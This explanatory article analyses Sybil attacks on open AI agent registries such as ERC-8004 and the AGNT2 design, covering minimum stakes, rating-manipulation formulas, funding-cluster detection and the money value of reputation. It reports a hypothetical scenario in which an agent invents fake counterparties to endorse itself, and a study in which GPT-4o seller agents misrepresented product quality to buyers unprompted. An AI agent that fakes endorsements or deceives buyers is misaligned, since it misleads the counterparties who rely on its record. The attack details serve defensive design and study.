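# Minimum stakes against fake identities in open AI agent registries

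## Agent registries, fake identities and stake

An agent registry is a public list that gives AI agents identities, so that others can look an agent up before dealing with it. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task, carries it out with software tools, and may spend money doing so. Some registries are permissionless, meaning anyone can add an entry without approval or proof of who is behind it. One operator can then list a thousand agents and have them vouch for each other. One proposed defence is to require a minimum stake for each identity. A stake is capital that the holder of an identity must lock up to stay on the list, so an attacker with more fake agents has to lock up more money. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much the fake agents can earn and how much money the attacker already has.

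### Hiring a stranger

*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a blockchain built around agents, gives the everyday example of an agent that produces content. It calls a transcription service, passes the transcript on for translation, and pays each supplier directly. The suppliers are also agents, but they belong to other principals, the people, organisations or systems that each control one or more identities. A human buyer would look at brands and reviews, and could go to court as a last resort. *Anduin* (2026), a paper on ratings for agent marketplaces, notes that autonomous agents cannot use any of these efficiently. The sums are also often too small to sue over, such as a fraction of a cent.

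The problem hardly arises inside one company, because the company runs every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts that setting with "open environments", where no central body sets the rules and strangers distrust each other by default. The usual solution is reputation. Before hiring a counterparty, an agent checks whether others have dealt with it and how that went. This requires a lasting name for each counterparty and a shared place to keep the history attached to that name. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, provides both.

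### Wallets, contracts and payments

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An account on it is an address, a string of characters derived from a secret cryptographic key, and whoever holds the key can spend from the address. People usually call the address and key together a wallet. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. It runs as written and can hold money and release it under fixed conditions, so it can lock up a stake without a bank or trustee. The sender of each transaction pays a small fee, called gas.

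Agents can pay each other through x402, an open protocol. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study of ERC-8004 across several blockchains, describes how it works. A client program requests something from a server, such as one call to a translation service. The server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The client repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation. A third party called a facilitator verifies the authorisation and settles the payment on the blockchain, usually in USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. The blockchain then records the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount, but not whether one person holds both addresses.

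According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), x402 helps an agent pay, and ERC-8004-style registries help a counterparty decide whether to trust that agent.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) first appeared as a draft in August 2025. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It consists of three registries, each a smart contract meant to exist once per chain.

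The Identity Registry gives each agent a number. Registering creates a token that belongs to a wallet address, and the owner can transfer it like any other token. The token can link to a registration file in which the operator states the agent's name, what it does and where to reach it. The operator can also register with no information and add the link later. Another field holds the address where the agent receives payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, its software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. An ERC-8004 entry guarantees only that some wallet controls the agent's number.

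The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each consisting of the rater's address, the rated agent's number, a score, and two free-form tags naming what the score measures, such as uptime. The rater can optionally link to a longer file containing proof of payment. A rater can also revoke a rating, which flags the record without deleting it. The registry keeps no official score. Whoever consults it chooses which raters to count, and the contract returns the mean of their ratings.

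The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might re-run the job with its own money at risk, supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, or rely on an attestation from secure hardware. It would then record a verdict. As of May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no live deployment of this registry on the three chains they studied. For now, an agent using ERC-8004 to assess an unfamiliar agent must rely mostly on ratings.

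Registrations have grown quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, and the counter in Lehmann's *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) has since reached 1,172,447. ASPERN, a commercial tracker, counts 941,317 registrations with 703,467 distinct owners, possibly fewer than Lehmann because the two cover different chains. Neither total measures the number of working agents. Lehmann finds a valid, retrievable registration file for only 87,754 entries, about 7 per cent. An owner on a blockchain is an address, so distinct owners are not necessarily distinct people.

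### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name in or before 2002, taking it from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. John Douceur's 2002 paper on how identities relate to an attacker's resources made the name standard.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the attack with four identities. An attacker registers A, B, C and D, then has A, B and C report good experiences with D. Another agent looks D up, sees the three good reports and hires it. Payments may even have accompanied the reports, but the money only moved between the attacker's own wallets. A synthetic interaction is a recorded job, payment or rating with the same principal on both sides.

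Holding many identities becomes an attack only when the holder passes them off as independent. A firm that runs forty honest agents has good reason to register all forty, and some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 identities on Base to one account associated with the platform Nookplot, which had passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Raw counts are therefore hard to interpret. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or close to ninety agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. The ratio shows how easily one person can register many agents, but not how many people did so to deceive others.

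Identities for people are harder to multiply than wallet addresses because they usually depend on something scarce outside the network, such as a passport, a phone number or a credit card. A wallet address is computed from only a random number, so an ordinary laptop can produce them in bulk, and the same program can answer for all of them. A person doesn't have to do the registering either. Reid and colleagues describe agents in a long-running experiment, the AI Village, that enter themselves in public agent registries.

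The only remaining cost is gas, and it is small. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 446 batch transactions that together created 15,607 agents, nearly half of all agents registered on that chain. The largest created 182. Submitting a rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

The deployed contracts have one rule against self-promotion: an agent's owner, or an operator the owner has authorised, cannot rate that agent. The rule applies to addresses, so an owner can get round it with a new wallet, and Xiong and colleagues find signs of coordinated rating on all three chains. An intermediate draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, was stricter and required the rated agent to sign a permission for each rater first. This keeps out hostile strangers but doesn't stop an attacker who controls both the agent and the rater, and Sybil attacks remained possible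 according to the draft itself.

Cheap identities also let an agent that has cheated a client drop its old name and register under a new one, so a bad record stays only with agents that keep their names.

### The life of a stake

A stake makes each identity cost money to hold. Suppose a registry sets its minimum stake, S, at $50. To activate a new identity, the holder sends at least $50 to a smart contract. The money stays there while the identity is active, so the holder cannot spend it or invest it elsewhere.

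If someone proves misconduct under the registry's rules, the contract confiscates part or all of the stake. This penalty is called slashing. The rules also determine whether the money goes to the victim, to whoever proved the case, or to nobody.

When a holder asks to withdraw, the identity stops being usable, but the money normally comes back only after a delay, often called an unbonding period. Without the delay, a cheat could take back the stake at the first sign of a complaint. The lock period, T, is the whole time the capital has to stay in place, including the unbonding period. An honest holder then gets back the full $50 and has lost only the use of it in the meantime.

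AgentChain, a system for checking outsourced computation, has most of these parts. Its developers say in the public discussion thread on *ERC-8004* that the watchers who monitor results must put up a stake to register and wait out an unbonding period when they leave, and that they can be slashed. After a worker returns a result, anyone has 24 hours to dispute it, or up to 48 when the network is congested. The two sides then narrow their disagreement round by round to a single step of the computation, which takes eleven rounds or fewer for four billion steps. A proof of that step settles who was right, and the loser forfeits its collateral.

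That procedure works because a computation has a correct answer, but re-running a job cannot show whether two wallets belong to the same principal. A registry may therefore find it much easier to slash an agent for a false result than for being one of fifty agents with the same owner. If nobody can prove common control, the attacker gets the stake back when the lock period ends, like any other staker.

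### Task bonds and burned fees

Two other charges resemble an identity stake and act quite differently on an attacker.

A task bond is collateral tied to the value of a job. AgentBond, which its developers present in the same thread, has agents lock USDC before they accept work. If the agent fails, the client receives the bond as compensation. A translation agent taking on a $200 job might lock $40 and get it back on delivery. This protects real clients well but does much less against synthetic interactions, because a fake client never complains. The agent gets its bond back as soon as the fake job ends, so it can use the same $40 for a hundred fake jobs in a row. An identity stake can't be reused this way, because each identity needs its own stake for as long as it exists.

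A burned fee is a payment for registering or rating that the payer never gets back, even with good behavior. An early implementation of ERC-8004 charged 0.005 ether, Ethereum's currency, to register an agent. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that this amount could be trivial or substantial depending on the application and the market, and that people unwilling to pay would set up rival registries. The developers replied that the next version would drop the fee.

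An attacker who registers a thousand fake identities at a burned fee of $50 each immediately loses $50,000. A $50 stake per identity ties up the same amount, but the attacker gets all of it back if no one catches them. The fee requires no disputes or waiting period, but every honest newcomer must also pay it and never gets it back.

### Where the minimum stake stands

ERC-8004 requires no stake to register an agent or to rate one. Xiong and colleagues write that a rater needs "no stake, no registration, and no prior interaction". The standard does mention stake, but in reference to validators who put money at risk when they re-run a job, and De Rossi and colleagues left even those validators' incentives and slashing to outside protocols.

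One participant in the standard's discussion thread wrote that nothing deterred spam without economic weight behind agents' claims, and proposed bonds in which one agent locks a minimum amount of tokens on another as a sign of trust. The minimum would vary with the other agent's reputation. Others answered that developers could add staking on top of the standard and choose a mechanism to suit their own use, and that a bond without a way to settle disputes gives most applications too little security. Xiong and colleagues recommend that influence over a score should cost more as more value depends on that score. A minimum stake is tied to an identity, but one of their two suggestions is a stake tied to feedback, which is slashed after a successful dispute.

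A minimum stake for every identity would therefore be an addition to the standard. AgentChain already requires a stake from its watchers. If a registry required a minimum stake S from every agent, an attacker who wanted K fake counterparties would have to lock K times S. *Anduin* calls defeating Sybil attacks "straightforward" for designers who are free to alter the protocol, since deposits, computational puzzles or credentials all make fake identities costly. Imposing some cost is indeed simple, but whether fake identities cost more than they bring in depends on the size of S.

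## How fake counterparties manufacture reputation

When an attacker has locked a stake of S for each of K agents, nobody yet has a reason to hire those agents. Ruan and Zhang's April 2026 threat analysis for their agent blockchain, AGNT2, describes how the attacker uses them to build a reputation.

### Trading with yourself

A client looking for a supplier on AGNT2 can search by capability, price and minimum reputation score. An agent below the minimum doesn't appear in the results. The attacker wants to raise one agent's score to that minimum without waiting for real customers.

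Suppose one principal registers six translation agents. The first sends the second a signed request with a payment, which the system holds in escrow until the job ends. The second returns a signed response, which releases the payment and adds a completed job to the second agent's record. The other four can then hire the second agent in the same way. The translations can be gibberish, since the fake clients won't complain. AGNT2 is designed to prove that the request, payment and response came in the right order, but it can't prove that a language model's output is any good.

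Fake counterparties can also generate volume cheaply, because two agents that deal with each other often can open a direct channel, each putting down a deposit, and settle up to 1,000 exchanges in one ledger transaction. Ruan and Zhang assume that the attacker can generate as many exchanges as those deposits allow and can time them to resemble ordinary traffic. An agent's score decays when it is dormant, so the ring has to keep trading. Once the favoured agent's score passes the minimum, strangers start to find and hire it.

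The attacker holds every key in the ring, so all these signatures are genuine. The attacker can't sign for an agent outside the ring, so it can't invent a job from a well-known publisher. It also can't write a score directly into the ledger, because the system computes scores from recorded jobs. It must post another stake for each member it adds to the ring.

### The stake rule in AGNT2

Ruan and Zhang want the scoring formula to give more weight to the number of distinct counterparties than to the number of jobs. Further jobs for the same few clients would then add less and less to the score, which would grow "at most log-linear". To keep raising the score, an attacker would need more clients, each with its own stake.

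For this to deter anyone, they write, the minimum stake must be "calibrated above the per-interaction reputation yield". That yield is the money value of the extra reputation from one faked interaction. The rule compares a sum locked once per identity with a gain that can recur at every job, and this difference will matter when someone sets the minimum stake.

A statistical check supplements the stake. In ordinary traffic, a few partners tend to account for most of an agent's jobs, while many others account for only a few each, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A ring that spreads its jobs evenly breaks this pattern, so AGNT2 would freeze its reputation pending review. But the attacker in the same threat analysis can imitate ordinary traffic, so the check would mostly catch careless rings.

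This is still a design, and nobody has built the layer that would keep the scores. Ruan and Zhang set no value for the minimum stake or for the weight on distinct counterparties, and they leave the bounds on Sybil attacks to later work. The planned record for each agent counts completed, timed-out and disputed jobs but not distinct counterparties, so the formula would have to get that number elsewhere, such as from the job history. Ruan and Zhang nevertheless rate the design's protection against Sybil attacks as "High" and against collusion rings as "Medium", based only on analysis.

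### Moving a mean score

An attacker on ERC-8004 can skip most of this work, because reviewers need neither a registration nor a past job. OB-David reports in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that ordinary wallets, rather than agents, gave most of the feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, and that about 95 per cent of the agents had no reviewer. A minimum stake for registered agents would therefore cost a fake reviewer nothing unless reviewers also had to stake.

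The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and Xiong and colleagues work out how far an attacker can move it. Take an agent with n ratings that average m. The attacker wants the average to be τ and adds one rating, v. The new average is (nm + v) / (n + 1). Setting that equal to τ gives:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, an attacker can raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80, or 190. That exceeds a 100-point scale, but the contract accepts numbers as large as 10^38, positive or negative, because developers also use the field for quantities such as revenue and response time. An attacker can use the same formula to lower a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

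A cap on ratings would stop this, but the attacker could still submit several top ratings. If the highest permitted rating is v_max, then k top ratings move the average to (nm + k × v_max) / (n + k). The number needed to reach τ is:

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

If ratings are capped at 100, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, and an agent with a hundred needs a hundred more. A long honest history therefore makes the score harder to move, but few agents have one. Rated agents average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. On each chain, the median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer. These results cover only the kinds of rating that appear to use a 0 to 100 scale.

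One wallet can submit all k ratings. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Even if every reviewer had to stake, an attacker could submit any number of ratings for one stake, and a plain mean would count them all. A stake per identity limits the attack only if the score also limits how much each identity can contribute, as the AGNT2 formula is supposed to do.

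Both formulas assume that the client counts every reviewer. A client that counts only reviewers it already trusts can ignore the attacker's wallets, which is why the standard tells clients to choose their reviewers. But a new client has no trusted reviewers yet, and no services exist to rate them.

### What a rating costs and what an agent earns

The median agent needs one top rating, so the typical attack costs at most the gas for one rating, which ranges from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments that agents' wallets had received on Base. The median was $0.70 per agent, or 259 times the cost of a rating on Base. The mean was $16.74, so a few agents earned far more than the rest.

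That ratio compares the cost of one rating with everything the agent has received. It is not a rate of return, because the attacker gains only the extra income that a better score brings, which the study did not measure. The median and mean cover only agents to which the researchers could attribute at least one payment. Including every registered agent would lower the median, because so many have no recorded payment.

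The totals understate what some agents earned, because the researchers left out payments into wallets shared by several agents and payments that passed through an escrow contract. But some of the payments they did count may not have come from customers, since a principal can pay its own agent through x402 just as easily.

### Reviewers with the same funder

To look for past manipulation, Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026 and traced where the reviewers' wallets got their first money. A new wallet is empty, so someone usually has to send it money before it can pay gas. The researchers grouped two reviewers together if the same wallet made that first transfer to both. They also followed chains of transfers, so if A first funded B and B first funded C, they grouped B and C. They did the same for reviewers on different blockchains who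 were funded by the same address.

Xiong and colleagues treat reviewers with a shared funder as suspected Sybils. They then remove those reviewers' ratings and check which agents still have ratings. The table gives the results.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
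| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The BNB Smart Chain figures depend on very few people or programs. The test flags about 45 of the 76 reviewers there, and 20 of them share one funder. Those 20 submitted 21,863 ratings, roughly three quarters of the chain's total, including 6,295 within 24 hours.

Some groups of wallets are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Fifty-six of the wallets also prepared identically, making exactly eight transactions before the ratings began. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89 per cent of those ratings were 100.

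Much of the flagged activity looks less like self-promotion. If principals were inflating their own agents' scores, removing the flagged ratings should lower them. This happens on Ethereum, where scores fall by a median of 11 points among agents that also have unflagged ratings, and by nearly 16 among those with a valid registration file and a declared service. But removing the flagged ratings raises scores by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changes them on Base. The 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain who share one funder mostly gave scores of 70, too low to lift an agent past a threshold of 90.

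On Base, flagged reviewers also rated thousands of agents with no link to a registration file. Clients can't use the registry to find out what these agents do or how to reach them, so high scores do little for the agents' owners. Common labels on Base ratings include "contractrisk" and "counterparty", and some of these ratings may come from automated services that score every agent they find. Xiong and colleagues describe the largest groups as more consistent with automated reputation seeding than with independent reviews.

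The funding test also compares reviewers only with each other, not with the owner of the agent they rated. A shared funder may show that one party is posting under several names, but an interaction is synthetic only if the same principal is on both sides.

### Innocent reasons to share a funder

Unrelated people can share a funder because an exchange sends many customers' ether withdrawals from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but an exchange's withdrawal wallet is often an ordinary account.

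A platform that signs up real users can leave the same trace if it gives each of them a little money for gas. Base has such platforms. Nookplot registered thousands of identities and passed them on, and Execution Market sponsored registrations and transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses. This doesn't show that either platform funded any reviewers, but if one did, its honest users would look like a Sybil ring.

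On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and the test flags 92.6 per cent of them, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence at all. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a cited payment is weak evidence that a rating is genuine, since the registry doesn't verify the claim. But 669 of these ratings include a code that leads to an actual transfer, and in 668 cases the money went into the escrow contract of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. The funding records can't show whether a ring was paying itself through the marketplace or many of these reviewers were real customers whose wallets had a common funder for ordinary reasons.

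Researchers who study airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to early users, have the same problem and look for several signs at once. In *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, Liu and Zhu (2022) searched for accounts that behaved alike and received money in a regular pattern. They argued that similar behaviour alone proved little, because many users might have followed the same online tutorial. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) adds timing and balances, because fake accounts tend to receive their first gas money at around the same time and to hold just over the minimum needed to qualify. The paper's model identified 92 per cent of the Sybil addresses in its test, while simpler models flagged too many honest users to be practical.

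By this standard the 80 wallets on Base are a strong case, because their funding, timing and behaviour all match. But the rule behind the headline percentages doesn't count contract funding, so it wouldn't link these wallets through the contract that funded them. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid a funding link by using a contract. The 90.6 per cent for Base therefore includes an unknown number of honest reviewers and misses an unknown number of fake ones.

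Regardless of this test, the ratings have little evidence behind them, since at least 98.7 per cent on each chain cite neither a payment nor a task. During the study period, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base sent even one payment of the type x402 uses.

### An agent that finds the attack by itself

In all these cases a person could have planned the attack, but Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent comes up with the attack. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned their report from the Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

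In the scenario, an agent looking for a way to raise its reputation comes up with a Sybil attack, in which it creates fake counterparties that endorse it. Another agent mistakes these endorsements for independent ones and goes ahead with the deal. A real customer may have left a warning, but the fake praise obscures it.

The scenario is hypothetical, and Reid and colleagues report no case of an agent doing all of this unprompted. Some parts of it already occur separately. Agents in the AI Village enter themselves in public registries. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated market exploited a rating system without being instructed to.

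In that market, sellers running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decided each round what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. A seller could therefore charge the high-quality price for a product that cost less to make. When ratings were the only safeguard, the sellers misrepresented their goods. They deceived buyers less in a version where they could back a claim with money they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged it. The sellers couldn't open extra accounts, so the experiment didn't test whether they would invent customers.

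A stake might hinder an agent more than it hinders a person, because an agent may control only a small budget. With one dollar for gas, an agent could submit about 370 ratings on Base at the median price. If every reviewer identity required a $50 stake, the agent would need much more money, and asking its principal for more could expose the plan.

But an agent could also take over existing identities. Reid and colleagues cite work by Cui and Du on debates between agents, in which an attacker used the minority of participants it controlled to steer the others towards its chosen conclusion. An attacker who hijacks agents in a registry that requires stakes doesn't have to put up the money, because the agents' owners already have.

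## What a faked interaction is worth

Raising an agent's score costs an attacker something straight away, but the score itself pays nothing. A rating of 90 also has no unit of money, so nobody can compare it with a stake in dollars without first estimating what a better score brings in. The reputation yield is that estimate:

reputation yield = points gained × money value of a point

A point may be worth more at one end of the scale than at the other. The yield is then the agent's expected income at the new score minus its expected income at the old one.

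Yield can be measured per interaction or per fake identity, and the two figures can be far apart. Suppose an attacker runs 20 fake clients, each hires the favoured agent 50 times, and the agent's better score then brings in an extra $500 from real customers. The yield is $500 / 1,000, or $0.50, per interaction and $500 / 20, or $25, per fake identity. The AGNT2 rule calls for a minimum stake above the yield per interaction. A registry that followed it literally could set the minimum stake at $1, and the attacker would lock $20 in fake clients to gain $500.

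Both figures are averages, and the next fake job may add much more or much less than the average. They also depend on the period they cover, because a better score can bring in money for a week or for a year.

### How the scoring rule sets the yield

Take a plain mean first. If an agent has n ratings averaging m out of 100, one more rating of 100 raises the average by:

(100 − m) / (n + 1)

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, one fake rating of 100 raises its average by 1.8 points. A second adds 1.5 points, and each further one adds less because the average can't pass 100. If a point were worth $5, the first fake rating would be worth about $9 and the second about $7.60. If the agent had a hundred ratings with the same average, the first fake would add only 0.2 points, worth about $1. An agent with no ratings, the usual case on Ethereum, reaches an average of 100 with a single fake.

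Many clients will use a score more crudely than this. A program looking for a supplier may discard every agent below 90 and choose among the rest by price. The agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten top ratings to pass that filter. After nine it stands at 89.5 and is still excluded, so it gains nothing until the tenth. If passing the filter is worth $100, the ten ratings yield an average of $10 each. Where one rating is enough, as it is for the median rated agent on all three chains, that rating yields the full $100. Raising the threshold to 95 makes little difference. Xiong and colleagues calculate that more than 60 per cent of agents would still need no more than five top ratings.

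Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. An attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control a median completely. Early fakes are therefore nearly worthless once an agent has a long record, but an agent with two ratings gets little protection. Xiong and colleagues also recommend capping each reviewer's contribution and giving more weight to scores that come from many distinct reviewers with evidence of a real interaction.

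A weight on distinct counterparties changes the yield in a different way. Here is an illustrative rule, which no registry uses, for an agent with K distinct counterparties and N interactions in total:

score = min(K, 20) / 20 × ln(1 + N)

The first factor rises with each new counterparty and stops rising at 20. The second is a natural logarithm, so it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The table shows the resulting scores.

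| Distinct counterparties | 100 interactions | 1,000 interactions | 10,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.91 | 9.21 |
| 40 | 4.62 | 6.91 | 9.21 |

With 20 counterparties, going from 100 to 10,000 fake interactions only doubles the score, from 4.6 to 9.2. Going from one counterparty to 20 multiplies it by 20. At 10,000 interactions, one more fake job adds about 0.0001 to the score, while each of the 20 counterparties accounts for 0.46, twice as much as at 100 interactions. A stake can work in this situation because the attacker has to pay for each identity, and a higher score depends mostly on having more identities.

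The twenty-first counterparty adds nothing to that agent's score, but the attacker can still use it. In a ring of 21 agents that all trade with each other, every member has 20 counterparties and gets the full diversity weight. Ruan and Zhang allow for this when they describe colluders lifting "one or more members" past the threshold. Suppose a top score is worth $500. If the attacker promotes one agent, the gain is about $24 per identity. If the attacker promotes all 21 and finds enough customers for each, the gain is $500 per identity. The real figure would probably lie in between, since the agents would compete for the same work.

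Ruan and Zhang envision a similar score, but the record they plan for each agent omits the number of distinct counterparties. If a developer built the score from completed jobs alone, it would lack the first factor, and an attacker with one fake client and 10,000 jobs would score 9.2 instead of 0.46.

Ruan and Zhang also let a governance process set the formula's parameters, so participants can change how they measure trust without replacing the software. Any such change would alter the yield, and a stake that was high enough under the old weights might be too low under the new ones. Other designs start from the pattern of payments. *Anduin*, for example, models buyers and sellers as a payment graph.

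### From score to money

An agent can make money from a better score in three ways. It may get more jobs, charge more for each job, or receive a larger sum that it can steal before it disappears.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) puts all of this into one economic model. It describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. F is the score, and M is the depth of the record behind it, with recent activity counting for more. A demand function, v(F, M), gives the amount of business clients entrust to an agent with that reputation.

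They don't insist on one formula for v, but they assume that it has certain properties. Demand is zero if either the score or the depth is zero. It rises with each of them, by less and less. The two also reinforce each other, so a better score attracts more extra business when the record behind it is deeper. In their numerical examples they use:

v(F, M) = √F × √M

Raising an agent's score from 0.6 to 0.9 increases demand by only 0.017 if the record is thin, with M at 0.01. If M is 0.81, the same improvement increases demand by 0.157, about nine times as much. Five perfect ratings on an otherwise empty record would therefore attract little business, and so would a long record of poor work. A faked job that ends in a top rating raises both the score and M.

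Gatta and colleagues don't solve that last step. They model agents that build a reputation by doing good work, and they leave manipulated ratings as an extension. But clients respond to the record they can see, so the demand function should apply to a faked record for as long as clients believe it.

An agent can turn demand into income in two ways. If it keeps working honestly, it earns a fee of f × v in every period. If it cheats, it takes θ × v once, where θ is the share of the entrusted value v that it can steal, and then has to start again with a poor reputation. In their examples, Gatta and colleagues assume that f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7, without estimating either from a market. At these values, the extra demand of 0.157 is worth 0.0094 per period in fees or 0.11 in a single theft, nearly twelve times as much.

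Whether the theft is the better deal depends on how much the agent cares about later income. Let β be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, Gatta and colleagues show that extra reputation makes cheating relatively more attractive if:

θ > f / (1 − β)

With their numbers, this happens when β is below about 0.91. An impatient agent then becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation improves. Their model also includes a stake, which reduces what a thief keeps but ties up honest agents' money.

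The share θ varies widely with the kind of work. A translation agent can keep the payment for a job it never does, while an agent that manages a client's savings might take the savings. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments in agent markets, points out that ERC-8004's reputation system does not limit this exposure. A buyer that bases a payment decision directly on a global score may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk.

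### What a good record earned on eBay

The best evidence on what a reputation is worth comes from markets. Comparing the prices that well-rated and poorly rated sellers get doesn't isolate the value of reputation, because well-rated sellers may also have more experience, write better listings, answer questions faster and sell better goods.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) got round this with a field experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new identities that he also ran. He provided the same service for both, and listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice that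 they matched.

After discarding two pairs with mismatched starting prices, the researchers found that the established identity sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new ones 56 per cent. They estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 19 per cent. A different treatment of lots that sold at the minimum bid raises the estimate to nearly 20 per cent.

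The reputation yield also depends on how many sales follow. A dealer who sold 1,000 lots at the median price, with a premium of $1.23 on each, would gain $1,230, or about $0.62 per rating if spread evenly over 2,000 ratings. With only ten sales, the gain would be less than a cent per rating.

An even spread is probably wrong, though. The new identities each collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the experiment, and the researchers detected no benefit from them. This fits poorly with a demand function in which the first additions to a record matter most. But the experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

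The researchers also faked some ratings, using fictitious accounts to buy lots from three of the new identities and leave one or two complaints on each. In 35 more matched pairs, the sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and the sellers without them sold 16, and what buyers would pay did not differ significantly. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score next to the listing, which the complaints barely changed, and never opened the detailed record.

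Part of the 8.1 per cent may not come from the public score. Previous customers who had left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24 per cent of the bidder-and-lot combinations under his own name, against 11 per cent under the new ones, so some bidders may have remembered a good purchase, which an attacker can't fake. The experiment also covered only one kind of product. Resnick and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of eBay, three of which found no benefit from positive feedback. One of the larger estimates comes from a study of golf clubs, which found that sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned $45.76 more per sale than new sellers, a little over 10 per cent of the average price.

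### What bought reviews earned on Amazon

Swanson's reputation was genuine. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) provides the closest evidence for fake reputation. Their research assistants joined Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, left a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

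He and colleagues work out how many real sales a bought review has to generate to pay for itself. Let λ be the seller's margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. For goods on which Amazon takes 8 per cent, and with no commission to the reviewer, the number is:

(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

A product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make has a margin of 0.4. One fake review costs the seller about $19.40, including production, sales tax, and PayPal and Amazon fees. A real sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to cover each review. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. For cheap goods with very high margins, the number is about one, so fake reviews are most profitable for sellers who spend least on their products.

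In the weeks after recruiting began, the average product's sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, and its weekly rating rose by about 0.11 stars. If the $25 product gained four real sales a week, it would earn an extra $32, less than the price of two bought reviews. But those units include the fake reviewers' own purchases, and many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

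To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues took advantage of a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who happened to start recruiting around then got almost no increase in their review count, so the researchers used their 74 products as a comparison group for 1,307 others. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and earlier ratings.

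He and colleagues measured the result in sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The natural logarithm of sales rank fell by 0.375 for products whose fake reviews survived, relative to the unlucky products. They report this as a 45.5 per cent reduction, but it is a reduction of about 31 per cent; 45.5 per cent is the same gap measured from the lower number. Roughly half of the gap comes from the comparison group losing ground. The products with surviving reviews improved their rank by about 16 per cent relative to their own starting point. These percentages are changes in sales rank, not in units sold.

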